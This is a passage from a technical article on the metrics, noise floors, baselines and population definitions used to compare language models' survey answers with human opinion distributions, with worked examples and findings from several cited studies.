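The result is in scale steps, so it is easy to interpret, but it ignores how widely the answers are spread.

Other evaluators correlate profiles. They list a country's averages on n questions, x₁ to xₙ, and the model's averages on the same questions, y₁ to yₙ, and calculate

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

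A correlation doesn't change when an error shifts all the averages equally. It also doesn't change when a model shrinks all the differences by the same proportion, which is why Eriksson and colleagues reported a size ratio next to each correlation in their study of everyday norms.

### Comparing shares option by option

Total variation distance adds up the errors in the shares:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

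Total variation distance is the smallest fraction of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. It also equals the largest error in the share choosing any option or set of options. It is 0.20 for X, so no percentage calculated from X's answers is wrong by more than 20 points. It is 0.30 for Y, and the share answering 3 is wrong by exactly 30 points.

Kullback-Leibler divergence instead measures how much less probable the model makes people's answers than they really are:

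$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If people give an answer that the model never gives, qₖ is 0 and the divergence is infinite. The constant model, which always answers 3, is therefore infinitely far from country B, where 20 per cent of people answer 2 or 4. X has a divergence of 0.33 bits. Swapping the two distributions reverses the ranking. X is now infinitely far from B, because it sometimes answers 1 and nobody in B does, and the constant model's divergence is 0.32 bits. Hong and colleagues warn that whether a model is judged representative could depend on the order of the two distributions.

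The usual remedy for infinite values is to mix in a small share of a uniform distribution. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) uses a 1 per cent share to keep a related score finite. The constant model's divergence from country B is 0.88 bits with a 1 per cent share and 1.54 bits with 0.1 per cent, so it depends heavily on the size of the share, which has nothing to do with opinion.

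Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with M, the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

M includes every answer that the people or the model gives, so the divergence is always finite. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, and swapping the two doesn't change it. Readers have to check whether a paper reports the divergence or the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is its square root. A divergence of 0.25 corresponds to a distance of 0.50, so the same error looks twice as large. Shankar and colleagues used the divergence for Asian opinion, while GlobalOpinionQA uses the distance.

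Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares:

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\bigr)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance also runs from 0 to 1, but it gives much more weight to rare answers than total variation does. If a model gives one answer 1 per cent of the time instead of never, and another 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, total variation counts the two errors equally. In the Hellinger sum, the first error counts about 200 times as much as the second.

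These four measures ignore the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country answers 5 on a scale from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"), while one model always answers 4 and another always answers 1. Both models have a total variation distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance of 1, the maximum, and an infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence, even though the first model is only one point off and the second gives the opposite answer.

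### Counting how far answers have to move

Wasserstein distance takes the order into account by adding up the differences between the cumulative shares:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_k - G_k|$$

In the country where everyone answers 5, the model that always answers 4 has a distance of 1, and the model that always answers 1 has a distance of 4. Santurkar and colleagues chose the measure for OpinionQA because of a similar example. They argue that if everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should score better than one that answers "not at all".

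Williams and colleagues describe total variation as the special case of Wasserstein distance in which moving an answer counts as 1 however far it goes. This is why the two measures rank X and Y differently. Matching country B requires moving 20 per cent of X's answers by two steps each, a Wasserstein distance of 0.40, but 30 per cent of Y's answers by one step each, a distance of 0.30.

| Measure | X | Y | Closer to country B |
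|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.40 | 0.00 | Y |
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.30 | X |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, people first | 0.33 | 0.28 | Y |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.11 | 0.07 | Y |
| Hellinger distance | 0.33 | 0.23 | Y |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0.30 | Y |

The Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger measures lead to the same conclusion as Wasserstein here, but for a different reason. They penalise X for giving an answer that nobody in B gives, wherever that answer is on the scale.

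Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference in means. The two are equal when all the errors go in the same direction, as they do for X. Y has the right mean, so its whole distance comes from too much spread. Reporting both therefore helps separate a shift in opinion from an error in the shape of the distribution.

Wasserstein distance, measured in steps, is also never smaller than total variation, which is never smaller than Jensen-Shannon divergence. These limits can show that two figures don't come from the same data. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model in Taiwan, Shankar and colleagues list a Wasserstein-based score of 0.95 out of 1 beside a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.88. On questions with ten options or fewer, a divergence of 0.88 limits the score to about 0.90. The 0.95 probably describes the non-religious questions and the 0.88 the religious ones, so the two figures aren't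 evidence that the measures disagree.

### Options without an order

Wasserstein distance makes no sense for a question such as which party someone voted for. If everyone votes for party P and a model always names party R, the distance is 2 when the questionnaire lists the parties as P, Q, R, and 1 when it lists them as P, R, Q.

Researchers therefore often use different measures for different types of question. Ahnert and colleagues use total variation for votes and Wasserstein distance for five-point attitude questions, and Williams and colleagues make the same distinction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) and *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) use Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered options. *Reading Between the Tokens* treats education as unordered, although its levels are ordered, so confusing two neighbouring levels counts as much as confusing the lowest with the highest.

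*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances with equal weights, but one distance can still contribute more to the average than the other. If the Wasserstein distance is expressed as a fraction of the scale length, X has a Wasserstein distance of 0.10 and a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.33, so most of its combined score comes from the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

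### Spacing, scale length and "don't know"

Numbering the options from 1 to K assumes that all the steps are equally large. On a scale of "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", moving from "agree" to "disagree" then costs no more than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", although only the first move changes sides. An evaluator can give each option its own position sₖ instead:

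$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (s_{k+1}-s_k)\,|F_k-G_k|$$

The spacing between scale points can change which model ranks closer. X's distance from country B is 0.2 times the step from 1 to 2 plus 0.2 times the step from 2 to 3. If the scale is symmetric, Y's distance is 0.3 times the step from 2 to 3. X is then closer than Y if the outer steps are less than half as long as the inner ones. Nobody knows the true spacing, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a few plausible ones.

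Answers such as "neither good nor bad" need careful numbering if the questionnaire lists them last. Santurkar and colleagues give them the average value of the other options, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither" become 1, 2 and 1.5.

Questions also differ in length. The OpinionQA score allows for this by dividing each distance by its maximum before averaging over n questions:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{W_i}{K_i-1}\right)$$

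The division keeps ten-point questions from dominating the average. An error of one step counts as 0.33 on a four-point question and 0.11 on a ten-point one, which is reasonable if both scales cover the same range of opinion and differ only in how finely they divide it.

The resulting scores tend to look high. A model is farthest from the population when it always gives the answer at one end of the scale, and its distance is then the population's mean minus 1 or K minus that mean, whichever is larger. In countries A and B, where the mean is 3, this distance is 2 out of a possible 4, so no model can score below 0.50. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports a distance of 0.436, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese survey respondents. If the respondents' averages were near the midpoint, the largest possible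 distance would be about 0.5, so 0.436 would be close to the worst possible result.

"Don't know" and refusals have no place on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance and compare refusal rates separately. They found that models trained on human feedback refused less often than other models and came closest to people's refusal rates. Without that comparison, leaving these answers out can hide a large error. Suppose 30 per cent of people agree with a policy, 30 per cent disagree and 40 per cent don't know. A model that agrees and disagrees equally often matches the remaining answers exactly, but makes the public look far more decided than it is. If "don't know" were counted as a third option, the total variation distance would be 0.40.

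### What an average over questions hides

A model that is off by 0.05 on each of 20 questions has the same average distance as one that matches 18 questions exactly and is off by 0.50 on the other two. If those two questions are about religion, the second model may be unusable for a study of religion. Publishing the distances by topic, along with the few questions with the largest distances, would reveal the difference.

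The average also depends on how many questions each subject is split into. Pew often asks one question about a long list of things, such as how much a person's happiness depends on money or exercise, and OpinionQA treats each item on the list as a separate question. A subject with a ten-item list then counts ten times as much as a subject with one question.

Two benchmarks can also give the same model different scores just because one has more contentious questions. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's Wasserstein distance from American survey respondents grew as people's answers became more varied. Some of this increase is automatic, for the same reason that groups whose members disagree get low agreement scores.

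The choice of measure also affects how much the questions with the largest errors count in the average. When Shankar and colleagues switched from English to Sinhala prompts for Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, the model's average Jensen-Shannon divergence fell by about a third, but its average Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Hellinger distance behaves roughly like the square root of the divergence, so very large errors have less influence on its average. The switch may therefore have helped mainly on the questions where the model had been furthest off.

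The average can also improve while the largest errors shift to other people. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on the five groups it had represented worst, which reduced its average distance by 16.8 per cent. Its worst results were for elderly Americans before the training and for elderly Chinese people afterwards, and no group was among the worst both times.

### Scoring probabilities for individuals

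A person gives only one answer, so a distance between distributions can't score a prediction about that person. A scoring rule instead takes the model's probabilities and the person's answer, and returns a penalty. According to *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026), a rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. It is strictly proper if any other probabilities give a higher expected penalty.

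Suppose a person has a 70 per cent chance of answering "yes" and the model states a probability of q. If the penalty is the squared error, its expected value is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

This is lowest at q = 0.7, so a model does best by answering honestly. If the penalty is the absolute error, its expected value is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so a model would do best by claiming to be certain of "yes", for the same reason that the median minimizes the average gap between answers.

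Three common rules are strictly proper. Below, y is the person's answer, and the symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(q_k-\mathbf{1}[y=k]\bigr)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = -\log q_y$$

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl(G_k-\mathbf{1}[y\le k]\bigr)^2$$

The log score depends only on the probability the model gave to the person's answer, and is infinite if that probability was 0. Neither the log score nor the Brier score accounts for the order of the answers. The ranked probability score (RPS) does, because it adds up the squared errors on a series of yes-or-no questions: is the answer 1 or lower, 2 or lower, and so on. If a person answers 5, the Brier score is 2 whether the model put all its probability on 4 or on 1. The RPS is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

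The expected RPS splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RPS}] = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(G_k-F_k)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}F_k(1-F_k)$$

Here F is the true distribution for people with a given description. The first part is the model's error. The second part is the uncertainty that remains even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, and only more information about the person can reduce it.

The choice of distance measure changes the ranking of models in country A. The table compares two measures, the ranked probability score (RPS) and the average gap between a person's answer and the model's. For models that output probabilities, the gap uses answers drawn at random from those probabilities.

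| Prediction in country A | Average gap | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for everyone | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| National proportions for everyone | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 for city dwellers, 1 for villagers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correct urban and rural proportions | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Unlike the average gap, the ranked probability score (RPS) ranks a model that gives the correct national proportions above one that always answers 3, and a model that gives the correct urban and rural proportions above one that gives a single fixed answer for each group.

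Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied the score to 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The models received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and predicted their answers to 68 questions about work. For comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė predicted each answer from how often 163 other employees chose each option.

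All 14 models did 6 to 55 per cent worse than this simple prediction, and two did worse than giving every option the same probability. Reducing each model's probabilities to a single rounded answer made it 48 to 105 per cent worse than the simple prediction, which shows how much a proper score penalises false certainty. The profiles weren't very informative, since a regression trained on the other employees' profiles and answers improved on the simple prediction by only 1 per cent.

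The log score also placed all 14 models behind the simple prediction, but it penalized confident models more than the RPS did. GPT-6 Luna's decision version ranked in the middle by RPS but among the four worst by log score. The RPS suits evaluators who care about near misses on an ordered scale, while the log score is better for catching models that assign almost no probability to answers people give.

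### Separate checks of spread and of relations

A distance has no direction. If people answer like B and the model like Y, the Wasserstein distance is 0.30, and it is still 0.30 if people answer like Y and the model like B. The model shows too much disagreement in the first case and too little in the second. Williams and colleagues therefore report the average variance separately for people and for the model:

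$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i}{(\text{scale length}_i)^2}$$

On a five-point question, where the scale length is 4, this is 0.21 for country A, 0.01 for country B and 0 for the constant model.

Relations between answers to different questions need a separate comparison, and the result can depend on how the evaluator gets answers from the model. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rounded the decision models' predictions to single answers, the standard deviation of those answers was only 24 to 59 per cent of the human one. Drawing answers at random from the models' probabilities brought each question's distribution much closer to the human one. But because the draws for different questions were independent, it also weakened every model's match with the human correlations, by more than half for seven models.

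A model can also match the pattern of human correlations while making all of them too strong. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the Lithuanian employees and 0.36 in the typical language model that wrote out its answers. It therefore helps to report the typical error in the correlations alongside the match in pattern, as Williams and colleagues did.

Ahnert and colleagues also use distance correlation, which tests whether groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model's answers. It doesn't test whether the model matches each opinion to the right group. The swapped model, which exchanges the answers of city and countryside, would get a perfect score, so distance correlation can't replace a separate distance for each group.

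Combining all these checks into one score again requires arbitrary choices, such as how to weight them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit using the same Lithuanian survey, combined five components, including distributions, correlations and differences between groups. Under one alternative set of weights, the ranking of models correlated at only 0.50 with the original. Reporting the components separately lets readers apply their own priorities.

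The table matches the measures to the four benchmarks and to the type of question.

| Benchmark | Ordered options | Unordered options | Report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| National mean | Difference in means, in scale steps | Difference in the share choosing a stated option | Correlation of profiles, with the size of the differences |
| Full distribution | Wasserstein distance divided by scale length | Total variation or Jensen-Shannon | Variance, "don't know" rates and the worst questions |
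| Subgroup targets | Wasserstein distance for each group | Total variation or Jensen-Shannon for each group | The worst group, and the gaps between groups |
| Single people, one predicted answer | Average gap in scale steps | Share correct or macro F1 | The score of the best single answer for everyone |
| Single people, stated probabilities | Ranked probability score | Brier or log score | Spread of the simulated answers, and correlations between questions |

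## How sampling noise, baselines and question format change a score

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same five-option question 20 times and finds a total variation distance of 0.18 between its answers and a survey. The model could still be exactly right about the population, since 20 draws from the correct distribution typically land about that far from it. To interpret the score, the evaluator needs to know what a perfect model would get, and what a model that knew nothing about the population would get.

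### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance to expect from sampling alone. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, derives an upper limit for it. If option k has a true probability of pₖ, its share in n draws has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. The average size of an error is never larger than its standard deviation, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

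With five options and 20 draws, the outer limit is 0.25. For an estimate instead of a limit, assume that the errors are roughly normal, in which case their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations. If the five options are equally likely, each share has a standard deviation of 0.4/√n, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 0.8 \times \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

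The floor is therefore about 0.18 with 20 samples, 0.08 with 100 and 0.025 with 1,000.

Adding questions doesn't lower the average distance caused by sampling noise, because a distance can't be negative and so errors in opposite directions never cancel. A perfect model asked each of 1,000 such questions 20 times would still have an average distance of about 0.18.

The survey is also a sample, so with n model answers and m people, √(1/n + 1/m) replaces 1/√n in the floor. Comparing 100 model answers with a group of 50 people gives a floor of about 0.14. The floor is lower when people agree more. In country B, where 80 per cent give the same answer, it is half as high as in a population split evenly among five options, so a model that represented both populations exactly would appear closer to country B.

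### Splitting the human sample

For other measures and for weighted surveys, estimating the floor from the data is easier. The evaluator splits the respondents into two random halves, scores one half against the other as if the first were a model, and repeats this with new splits.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares language models with a split human sample on a questionnaire about belief in a just world. The two halves of the human sample had a Wasserstein distance of 0.05, with 95 per cent of splits between 0.02 and 0.09. Across model configurations, the average distance from people was 0.19, with the central 95 per cent between 0.04 and 0.36. Most configurations were clearly worse than a second sample of people, but the best were as good. A researcher who tried enough configurations could report one of the best and claim human-level agreement.

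When the score is a correlation, the human halves provide a ceiling, and it is easy to set that ceiling too low. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) has an example in which a model seems to beat people. When the researchers ranked survey questions on a measure of ideological difference, the two human halves correlated at 0.35. A model fine-tuned on data from 2024 correlated at 0.47 with a half. This is possible because a human half contains sampling noise of its own, while a prediction doesn't. If the halves correlate at r, a noise-free prediction can reach

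$$\sqrt{r}\ \text{ with one half,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}\ \text{ with the full sample}$$

For r = 0.35 these ceilings are 0.59 and 0.72, so the model still had room to improve. On the questions' mean answers, the two halves of the human data correlated at 0.98 and a model without fine-tuning reached 0.71, so human noise explains almost none of the model's shortfall.

The same check supports the finding that models misjudge where everyday norms differ. Eriksson and colleagues estimated an average ceiling of 0.90, while the correlations for the four models they tested were between 0.23 and 0.33.

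The held-out group has to be about as large as the simulated one. *Plausible but Not Valid*, the audit based on a Lithuanian employee survey, held back 53 of its 263 respondents, who scored about 0.83 out of 1 on its combined measure. Each model had 100 simulated respondents, so 0.83 is probably too low a ceiling.

### Answers that contain no information about a country

A baseline is a set of answers that anyone could produce without a language model. The table shows the total variation distance of three baselines from country A (40/10/0/10/40) and country B (0/10/80/10/0).

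| Baseline | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all options | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The midpoint every time | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The average of the two countries' shares | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The equal-shares baseline looks closer to country A and the midpoint baseline looks closer to country B, although neither uses any information about either country. For the same reason, a model that generally spreads its answers or chooses the middle will seem to favour some populations.

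Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built the equal-shares baseline into their score. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U equal shares, then

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect model scores 100, and a model no better than equal shares scores 0. Hu and colleagues divide by the average of TV(P,U) over a whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people are evenly split. A distance of 0.25 gives a score of 58 if people's answers are on average 0.60 from equal shares, but only 17 if they are 0.30 away. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, now old, on 20 datasets. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below 0, which means that giving every option the same percentage would have been more accurate, and their raw distances alone would not have shown this.

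In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models' answers with equal shares for every answer option, which led them to warn that models look closest to groups whose answers are evenly divided. Americans are split almost equally between male and female, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' adjusted answers were split almost equally on both questions. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of 25 questions.

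Later results support part of this. In SimBench, 35 of the 45 models did at least as well as the equal-shares baseline. Liu and colleagues measured how evenly six newer models spread their answers, on a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (equal shares). People averaged 0.75. The models' answer probabilities averaged 0.32, which is far too concentrated, although averaging over option orders might flatten them. When the same models stated percentages, they averaged 0.85, slightly flatter than people's answers. The bias towards evenly divided populations therefore seems to persist mainly in stated percentages, as with Mongolia.

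### The global average

Models can also cluster near the middle of the world's cultures. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The results for different countries were close together. India was the best-represented country by raw error because its published scores are close to the 20-country average.

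Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide each country's distance from that average by the models' error:

$$R_c = \frac{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}|G_{cd}-\bar{G}_d|}{E_c}$$

G_cd is country c's published score on dimension d, Ḡ_d is the average over countries, and E_c is the average error. The United States then has the highest ratio, 1.99, and India has 1.02.

They use the ratio to rank countries, but it also tests the models against a baseline. Guessing the global average for every country would give an error equal to the numerator, and so a ratio of 1. Only five countries exceed 1, and only the United States exceeds 1.13. For the other 15, the lowest of which is Bangladesh at 0.59, the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers.

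The ratio is biased in favour of countries with unusual scores. An error of 10 points gives a ratio of 3 for a country 30 points from the average, but 0.5 for a country 5 points away. Some of the error may also come from the questionnaire, as Hofstede warned against expecting new samples to reproduce his published scores.

Correlations need the same baseline. Rystrøm and colleagues listed the share of people in each country who were in favour on each of many topics. Most pairs of countries correlated at 0.7 to 0.95, so evidently the same topics are popular in most countries. If one shared pattern makes every pair of countries correlate at ρ, a model that reproduced only that pattern would correlate with each country at √ρ. For ρ = 0.85 this is 0.92, so a correlation of 0.9 with Denmark would be no evidence that a model captures anything specific to Danes. An evaluator can remove the shared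 pattern by subtracting each topic's average across countries before correlating.

Rystrøm and colleagues' own models had the opposite problem, with correlations of about 0.4 at best. The models' positions changed a lot between repeated answers, and this noise lowers the correlation with every country. Self-consistency predicted a model's score better than its ability in the language did. Human samples had a self-consistency of 0.66 to 0.84. Countries matched one another better than they matched themselves, presumably because these samples were small.

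If a survey of the population already exists, the baseline can be much harder to beat. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that models approximated people's mean answers well but lost to a baseline that used only the overall distribution of human answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* uses a more detailed baseline, artificial respondents generated with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that preserves both the share of people giving each answer and the correlations between questions. A model that can't beat these respondents adds nothing to the survey data. This is a demanding test for a model meant to replace surveys, since in real use nobody would have the data to build the baseline.

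### Three ways to get a distribution

A model's distance from a population also depends on how the evaluator obtains its response distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods:

- reading the probability the model gives to each answer letter
- having the model write a sequence of 30 answers, such as ABBBA, as if sampling from a group
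- asking it to state the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

They tested five models on political and cultural questions and on how likely people were to read certain books. The table gives average total variation distances for two of the models when they were told which group to represent.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
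| Letter probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| *Equal shares, for comparison* | *0.363* | *0.363* |

GPT-4 did either much worse or much better than a baseline of equal shares, depending on the method. Flattening its letter probabilities halved the distance, so much of the original error was overconfidence. In a simpler experiment that separated overconfidence from ignorance, Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and had it simulate a flip. Its letter probabilities were far from the odds it had been given, but it came close when it wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated a percentage.

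They define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as the percentage by which the sequence's distance from the true distribution exceeds that of the stated percentages. It is 21 per cent for GPT-4 and 44 per cent for Anthropic's Opus model. But even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it, whereas stated percentages can match it exactly. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of the possible improvement over equal shares each method achieved. For GPT-4, this is (0.363 − 0.278)/(0.363 − 0.115), or 34 per cent, for the sequence and 37 per cent for the stated percentages, so most of its gap may be sampling noise. For Opus, the figures are 15 and 38 per cent, and noise can't explain that difference.

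Noise may also explain part of the finding that models have more trouble with taste in books than with politics. Each of 346 people rated 26 of 235 books, so each book got about 38 ratings, or about 19 from each party if the parties were equally represented. With four options, a sample of 19 people would typically be about 0.15 from the group's true distribution, so even a model that matched the true distribution exactly would have got a mediocre score.

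A fourth common option is to take only the model's most likely answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that this misestimated both average agreement and the response distribution, compared with repeated sampling, and that more repetitions didn't fix the problem.

### Knowing a population's answers and answering like it

Asking a model to state percentages tests what it knows about a population's answers. It could know these without answering as the population does, just as a Swedish pollster may know exactly how many Danes support a policy without answering questions as a Dane would. In SimBench, where the instruction-tuned models stated percentages, scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

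To replace a survey, it may be enough for a model to state a population's answer percentages accurately, because an ordinary random-number generator can then draw simulated respondents from them. But accuracy has to be judged against some standard. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.204 from the truth on average, compared with 0.250 for people guessing the same groups' answers. Meister and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because people are known to be poor at guessing their political opponents' views, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

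A claim about the opinions users encounter requires the model's own answers, which often differ from the option to which the model assigns the largest percentage when asked for a distribution. In the World Values Survey test by Liu and colleagues, the stated percentages scored higher than the answers mainly because their spread was more realistic, and they were not much better at identifying people's most common answer. A model can therefore earn a good score with percentages that favour an answer it would rarely give.

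Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters and the percentages it states, to keep the model's most likely answer while staying close to the stated percentages. Across six models, the share of questions on which the top answers agreed rose from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, while the distance from people rose from 0.288 to 0.338. For one model, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth. The average is useful for detecting suspicious rankings, but it is harder to interpret than either distribution because the model neither answers in those proportions nor states them. Letter probabilities are also only a rough guide to what users see. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that models' multiple-choice answers don't always match what they write freely.

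Whether a model is more accurate when it states a distribution or when researchers sample from it depends on its training. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution, while models built to predict human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled. One of the latter, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

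### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's apparent culture stays the same when a question's format changes but its meaning doesn't. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore move a model from one country's position to another's.

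In another test, the models chose between job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating greatly changed their preference between long-term and short-term orientation but barely changed their preference on power distance. Instability on one dimension therefore does not reliably predict instability on another.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When GPT-4o had to favour one country or the other, it again produced a ranking. When the scale included a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal. The ranking alone is therefore weak evidence of a settled view, although GPT-4o could still have a leaning that affects decisions in which it can't stay neutral.

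Part of the instability may come from the method. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so each model gave only its most likely answer. If the probabilities of two neighbouring options on a four-point scale change from 51/49 to 49/51, that answer jumps by 0.33, although the underlying distribution has hardly moved. Using single answers also affects their finding that models told to answer as people from a given country were 1.9 to 6.1 times as far from human answers as countries were from one another. A single answer must be one of the four points, while national averages fall between them, so some of that distance would remain even if a model represented the country well.

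Evaluators can also cancel some format effects by reversing the options in half of the trials, as Williams and colleagues did. Such effects matter less when comparing groups, because a bias that affects every comparison equally can distort the scores without changing which group scores highest.

Nguyen and Ahmad placed newer models on the cultural map and found that variation caused by the measurement exceeded the difference between models in 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question. But the models' shared lean towards self-expression was still visible. This fits Khan and colleagues' view that their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own findings by changing the format.

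## Whose answers the reference should count

An evaluator who has chosen a distance measure and a question format still has to define the population. "Germans" could mean German citizens, people who live in Germany or people who speak German. All four benchmarks depend on this definition, including individual-level matching, because the evaluator has to choose the individuals from some population. They also require existing survey data from that population.

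The World Values Survey defines its populations by residence. Its 2017–2022 wave covers adults who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, which excludes people in prisons and care homes. Nationality, citizenship and language don't matter, so a Turkish citizen living in Berlin belongs to the German population rather than the Turkish one.

### Residents, users and affected people

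Residents are the natural choice for a claim about a country's opinion, since everyone who lives there counts, whether or not they use the model. The large value surveys also sample only residents among these populations.

The argument for counting users instead is that they receive the answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, expect a model's answers to suit people who speak the user's language. They tested eight models on ten countries, each of which the World Values Survey had surveyed in a single language. Switching the prompts from English to that language brought the models' stated percentages closer to the country's answers in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. But language is only a rough guide to who the users are, because the survey covers 12 Spanish-speaking countries and many people write to models in a second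 language.

Users and residents can differ a lot. Suppose 30 per cent of a country's people use a model, and 70 per cent of users but 40 per cent of non-users favour a policy. National support is then 49 per cent, so a model that matched its users exactly would overstate it by 21 percentage points. The user population can also change because of the model. If people who dislike its answers stop using it, the remaining users will resemble it more, and its score against users will rise without any change in its answers.

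Serving users from a country is also a different task from imitating its people. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared three types of prompt: those that gave the user's country, those that had the model play someone from that country, and those that asked how people there would answer. Across four models and 101 questions, the type of prompt made a large difference, and naming a country did not always bring the answers closer to those of its people.

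A model can affect people who never use it. Wightman and colleagues mention content moderation and search, where people may not know that a model is involved. If a model decides which posts to remove from a forum, the people who write and read the posts have the most at stake, but the model's "user" is the company that runs the forum. The affected population changes with each use of the model, so an evaluator would usually have to commission a new survey or reweight an existing one.

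### Weights within a country

Even a well-designed sample needs correcting before it represents a country's residents. In most rounds of the European Social Survey, about half or more of the countries draw a random sample of addresses and question one person at each (Kaminska 2020, *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data*). Someone who lives alone is then twice as likely to be picked as someone who lives with one other adult. A design weight therefore counts the person who lives alone half as much as the other.

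Post-stratification then corrects for some groups being less likely to take part. The European Social Survey adjusts its weights until the sample matches official labour force figures on age, gender, education and region (*ESS post stratification weights documentation*, 2023).

Suppose 30 per cent of a country's adults are graduates, but graduates make up 500 of the 1,000 people in a sample. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, and everyone else gets 0.70/0.50 = 1.4. If 80 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of the others support a policy, support rises or falls with the weights:

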